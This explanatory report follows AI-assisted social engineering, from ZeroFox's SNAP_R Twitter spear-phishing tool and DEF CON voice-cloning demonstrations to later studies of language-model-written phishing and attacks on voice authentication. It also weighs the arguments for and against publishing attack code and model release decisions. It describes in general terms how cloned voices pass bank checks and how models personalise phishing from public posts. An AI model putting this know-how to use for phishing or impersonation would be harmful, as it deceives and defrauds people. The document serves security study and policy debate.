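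There is no sign that Seymour and Aqil released any code. They announced none at DEF CON, and Tom's Guide mentioned only slides and audio clips on the conference website. Other white hats had been more willing to release tools. The abstract for *Vox Ex Machina*, a 2017 TROOPERS conference talk on attacking the same kind of system, promised "a tool release". Withholding a finished program probably did little to prevent misuse in this case, because the speech software and the training recordings were already public and they had explained how to combine them.

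The voice demonstration seems to have had a smaller audience than SNAP_R, staying mostly within the technology and trade press. It also came too late for the report that had helped carry SNAP_R to policymakers. As an attack, too, it reached fewer people:

| | SNAP_R | Voice cloning with free software |
|---|---|---|
| What it had to fool | people | speaker recognition software |
| Material needed on each target | recent public posts | five to ten minutes of clear speech |
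| Time for each further target | about nine seconds | about an hour of transcription and a night of training |
| Published success rate | 30% to 66% in the first test | none |
| Code | released | apparently not released |

The nine seconds come from SNAP_R's pace in the contest. Neither time includes setup, which took days of training in both cases. Even so, an attacker could send hundreds of tweets in the time it took to transcribe one person's speech, and many people had no suitable recordings online. But a cloned voice might be worth far more if it opened a bank account.

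The two demonstrations therefore relate to different parts of the 2018 report. SNAP_R used AI to make a familiar attack cheaper. Voice cloning fits what Brundage and colleagues called new threats, attacks that would be impractical without AI, since few people can imitate a stranger's voice well enough to fool anyone. At DEF CON, Seymour and Aqil described deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body, as the first widespread attack using machine learning. Brundage and colleagues had stated that no AI-based attacks were on record, but they wrote this in the chapter on computer security and discussed deepfakes as a political danger.

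### Voice authentication since 2018

Later researchers published success rates, which Seymour and Aqil had left out. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* (2023) described an attack that succeeded up to 99% of the time within six tries. Andre Kassis and his colleagues had identified the traces that give away computer-generated speech and written a program to remove them, so their attack also got past defences designed to catch clones.

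The 99% figure applies only to some of the weaker systems, and it counts an attack as successful if any of the six tries works. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 54% per try would produce it. Against Amazon Connect, a service for call centres, the University of Waterloo team succeeded 10% of the time with a single four-second attack and more than 40% of the time within thirty seconds. That is still a serious weakness in a system meant to guard accounts, particularly if callers can try again. Kassis thought voice authentication was better than no additional security but called the existing defences against spoofing "critically flawed".

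In February 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox fooled his own bank's voice check with some recorded speech and a synthetic voice, as Malwarebytes recounted in *New technique can defeat voice authentication "after only six tries"*. According to its abstract, the DEF CON talk *Exploiting Voice Cloning in Adversarial Simulation* (2024) was to include a recording in which a clone of the speaker's voice got past the checks of "several major institutions". Both men cloned their own voices, as Seymour had done. Their tests show that the voice check can fail, but a stranger might still have needed an account number or other personal details to reach that check.

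Companies that sell protection against cloned voices now say much the same as Seymour and Aqil. The security company Pindrop said in its introduction to Fitzgerald (2024), *Testing Voice Biometric Security Against AI Deepfakes* (updated October 2025), that voice authentication was not designed to withstand the deepfakes now used to attack call centres, and it urged every call centre using the method to test it. Pindrop has an interest in that message, but its advice implies that many call centres were still relying on voice checks.

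The amount of speech an attacker needs has fallen from minutes to a few seconds, about the length of a voicemail greeting. Seymour was easy to clone in 2018 because his conference talks were on YouTube. By March of that year, the Chinese technology company Baidu had already cloned voices in research from less than four seconds of audio, as Young (2018) reported in *New rapid voice cloning tech could spell end for voice authentication*. By March 2026, a few seconds were enough for realistic cloning with ordinary tools, according to *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (Gerstner, 2026). Candice Gerstner, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, listed speech-based authentication among the systems that now have to detect synthetic speech.

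## The argument over publishing the code

Seymour and Aqil apparently did not release their voice-cloning code, but ZeroFox put SNAP_R's code online for anyone to download. The argument over such releases is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from having working code rather than just a description.

### What ZeroFox released

In August 2016 The Register reported that people could download SNAP_R as a zip archive. The code is also on the code-sharing site GitHub, with the label "A machine learning based social media pen-testing tool". It is the most popular of ZeroFox's public projects there, with 144 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 40 forks, which are copies that users have made in their own accounts. Neither number shows how many people ran it or why. ZeroFox has probably not maintained it since November 2018, the date of the oldest update among the company's ten most recently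 updated projects, which don't include SNAP_R.

Seymour and Tully wrote in their white paper that the research and code were "for educational research purposes only". That label doesn't prevent misuse. The built-in defect was a stronger safeguard, though they said they could remove it for verified white hats, according to the article Computerworld carried.

The article didn't explain what the defect was or how they would verify anyone. The white paper and the slides don't mention a defect, and MIT Technology Review wrote only that ZeroFox was releasing "a version of the software". It is unclear whether the public code contained the defect.

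SNAP_R's place on the 2018 report's scale of openness depends on whether the public program worked. The release was near the open end if it did, but limited if the program was defective and only vetted users could get a working one. In their slides, Seymour and Tully listed the neural network's availability as "Public", by which they may have meant that they were releasing the trained network too, or only that anyone could get the software to train one.

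A defect might not have lasted long, because a programmer with the source code can find and repair it. It would mainly have stopped people who couldn't read the code, but they also stood to gain most from a finished program.

ZeroFox was following an established custom. Three years earlier, Internet News' *Black Hat* (2013) reported that Joaquim Espinhara and Ulisses Albuquerque, two consultants at the security company Trustwave, were releasing a similar tool at the same conference. The tool used people's online activity to make spear phishing messages more convincing.

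### The case for publishing

Seymour and Tully argued that SNAP_R would make people more aware of phishing on social media and let companies test their staff. Penetration testers already had the Social-Engineer Toolkit, a free program that prepares the fake page or harmful file used against a victim, but they still had to research their targets and write the messages themselves. Seymour and Tully thought that automating this work would make tests on social media practical. Seymour told The Cipher Brief that SNAP_R could also show a company how large its social media footprint was.

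Testing is a better reason to release the code than raising awareness, because a tester needs a program that runs. But an employer can permit tests only on its own staff and systems, not on Twitter. The white paper acknowledged that indiscriminate phishing would break Twitter's terms of service and get the accounts closed, and a tester might face the same problem even with the employer's full consent.

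Security researchers often defend attack tools with a more general argument, that defenders need to understand attacks. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) makes this case for offensive research "when proposed and done right", but acknowledges that the subject is sensitive even among security researchers. Evan Blair of ZeroFox said in the Cipher Brief interview that the company studied attacks to improve the machine learning in its defences. That is a good reason to build SNAP_R, but ZeroFox could have trained its own defences on it without sharing the code. The argument therefore supports publication only if other defenders used the code too.

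At least one outside researcher, Michael Bossetta, drew on SNAP_R's code for his own experiment, which found a lower click rate. ZeroFox had an interest in a high rate, so an independent test was valuable. The company could have sent him the code privately, but he would then have needed permission from the company whose claims he could check.

Seymour and Tully also expected criminals to get the capability anyway. They wrote in their slides that machine learning was becoming automated, "so black hats would have this capability soon". In their 2018 paper, they again expected adversaries to have it "in the near future" and said they were presenting the research to help people develop countermeasures.

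### What the code saved an imitator

Seymour and Tully's own figures allow a rough test of this last argument. Training the neural network cost about $86 in rented computing. The simpler Markov model trained in seconds, so an attacker using it would have paid almost nothing for computing.

Labour cost much more than computing. If Seymour and Tully worked full time for the two months the program took them, they spent nearly 700 hours on it between them. Both were also doctoral students and may have spent far less time on it, but even a tenth of that total is about 70 hours. Computing would cost an imitator more than 70 hours of labour only if they valued their time at less than about $1.25 an hour.

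The code therefore mainly saved an imitator work rather than computing costs. It saved less than the full two months, because the white paper had already described the design, so an imitator could skip many of the failed attempts. In the 2018 paper, for example, Seymour and Tully reported that their simple way of choosing a topic worked as well as more complex ones.

As Seymour and Tully expected, skilled criminals who thought it worth the trouble could probably have built something similar. Two doctoral students had done it in two months. The argument is much weaker for people who couldn't have written the program. There were probably many of them, since *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) describes SNAP_R as having required "significant expertise to develop".

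### The case against publishing

No named critic seems to have objected to SNAP_R's release. The outside experts reporters quoted, including the two in Information Security Buzz, discussed the danger without questioning the decision to publish. The arguments against publication therefore come from people writing about such research in general.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They were responding mainly to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where responsible disclosure often works well because a software maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically.

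Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, people trust a familiar voice on the telephone, and no company can send out an update to change that. Mark James of ESET made a similar point about SNAP_R in 2016, telling Information Security Buzz that getting people to check links before clicking "has, is and always will be one of the hardest topics" for businesses.

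The two also considered who gains from publication. It makes the most difference to attackers of middling skill, who can apply the work but couldn't have produced it. Publishing the code extends this group to less skilled attackers, whereas experts could rebuild the program from the paper. That fits SNAP_R well, since its code mostly saved programming work.

For the same reason, Shevlane and Dafoe were not satisfied with the argument that attackers would get the capability anyway. That may be true of governments with their own researchers, but they thought one should consider all potential attackers, not just the strongest. They also rejected the excuse that another team would soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise every team can use the others as its reason to publish.

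Raising awareness did not require publishing the code. Reporters worked from the white paper, the talk and interviews, and their stories did not depend on running the program. The live demonstration would also have worked with a private copy.

### Replies to the case against

One reply is that phishing on Twitter depends on the site as well as on users' habits, and Twitter could change the site for everyone at once. Shevlane and Dafoe count such central control as something that makes defence easier. Seymour and Tully reported in 2018 that Twitter's limits on automated activity were SNAP_R's largest bottleneck. In their slides, they also showed that Google's link shortener had accepted a malicious address, and suggested that such services might take responsibility for malware. Twitter could tighten its limits and Google could screen links without training users.

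But if Twitter and Google could fix part of the problem, the natural course was responsible disclosure, which meant warning them before the talk. Neither the white paper nor the slides mention such a warning. Large technology companies are also the defenders most likely to work out an attack themselves, as Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out, so they needed the code less than a small company would.

Others defended openness in principle. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, published his team's language model in full in 2019 and argued that such tools had to be accessible so that researchers could "expose and guard against" malicious uses. He had earlier criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, but his argument then was that such models weren't dangerous. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. Their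 success is good evidence that people trained in AI can rebuild a withheld model, but weaker evidence that criminals without that training can.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", but they didn't estimate the fraction or consider the wider benefits of open science in the comparison. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argues that releasing large general models favours attackers more than releasing ordinary software does. SNAP_R was much smaller, a program for one website, so these arguments apply to it only in part.

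On the evidence available in 2016, a limited release looks better than a full one. Penetration testers and researchers like Bossetta could have asked for the working program, while a casual attacker would have had to write one. The main drawback is that ZeroFox would have decided who got it, and it had a commercial reason to turn away competitors and critics.

### What happened afterwards

There seems to be no documented case of a criminal using SNAP_R. The day after the talk, McGill University said in a notice that there was no reason to think criminals were using a similar system. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no criminal has used SNAP_R, since such use is hard to recognise, as Brundage and colleagues had warned.

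Criminals do often rely on other freely available security software, as Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schneider (2020) noted in *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools*. Cobalt Strike, made for authorised penetration testing, has become a favourite among them. Duque Anton and his colleagues also found several well-established tools for the early stages of an attack, but fewer for the stages after a break-in. Phishing usually comes early, so criminals who passed over SNAP_R had plenty of alternatives.

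General language models could soon do most of the work that SNAP_R's code had automated. In *Turing in a Box*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, to write phishing emails for authorised tests. They did not have to train the model, which OpenAI ran on its own computers for six cents per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). In three exercises, AI-assisted and manually produced emails each went to 152 people, and the AI-assisted emails did better.

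The model wasn't solely responsible for the advantage, because people still selected and edited its emails. The second stage, which used spear phishing, had only 17 targets and no human comparison. The time saved may be the more reliable finding. Lim and colleagues noted that OpenAI took between five days and six months to review new users, while some other providers gave instant access without checking an email address.

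Their slides quote Philip Tully, who had returned to Black Hat in 2020 to speak about synthetic text. He said that sharing models helps people who aren't experts but also "gives a leg up" to those who want to use them maliciously. He was talking about open-source models in general, not SNAP_R, but he acknowledged a drawback that the 2016 white paper left out.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tested how convincing such messages had become. They gave five language models public Instagram posts from 200 people and had them write nearly 18,000 emails, none of which they sent. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough. Seventy volunteers, in two groups, then rated a sample of emails from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious). One group saw AI-written phishing, the other saw real phishing from an industry database, and both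 saw legitimate emails.

| Average suspicion, out of 5 | Group shown AI-written phishing | Group shown real phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 2.75 | 4.44 |
| Legitimate emails | 3.11 | 2.83 |
| Difference | −0.36 | 1.61 |

On average, the volunteers found the AI-written phishing slightly less suspicious than the legitimate emails. However, the real phishing emails were a weak benchmark. They came from a database of reported attacks, so someone had already recognised each one, and only 8.6% of the emails in the larger sample counted as personalised. The legitimate messages came from the archives of Enron, a company that collapsed in 2001, so their age may have made them look odd.

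Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured suspicion rather than clicks, and the volunteers weren't the people the emails described, so the result can't be compared with SNAP_R's 30% click rate. It does show that fluent, personalised phishing no longer requires the kind of programming Seymour and Tully did. The models included GPT-4 and others well behind the best available by 2026, so the study may understate what attackers can now do.

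AI can save attackers the labour of writing messages. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes the cost of copying and hosting real websites as another limit on spear phishing, one that AI programs able to write code could also weaken.

Withholding a tool like SNAP_R would achieve much less under these conditions than it might have in 2016. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), which cites SNAP_R as an early example, treats spear phishing as a difficult case for restrictions on AI capabilities and suggests that reducing harm may work better. It also points to discussions on criminal forums as a clear sign that people were using language models for spear phishing, though such discussions are better evidence of interest than of successful attacks.

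### Release decisions in the 2020s

Some researchers now hold back the parts of their work that would help an attacker most. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a study of phishing by text message, leaves out the personalised messages and the automation. *Whetstones* (2026), a paper on malicious software, describes plans for a public version in which the dangerous components are "structurally absent rather than switched off". That version should be harder to restore to working order than a program with a deliberate defect.

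AI companies face the same choice with models that can do far more than SNAP_R. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, and let them use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined that leap. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The selected organisations thus had about two months' head start to find and patch software flaws. A head start would help less against phishing, which has no equivalent patch.

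The Chinese company Moonshot couldn't choose who used Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so it removed cyberattack material from the training instead. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The change probably did even less to prevent phishing, because a model can learn to write a persuasive message from ordinary text.
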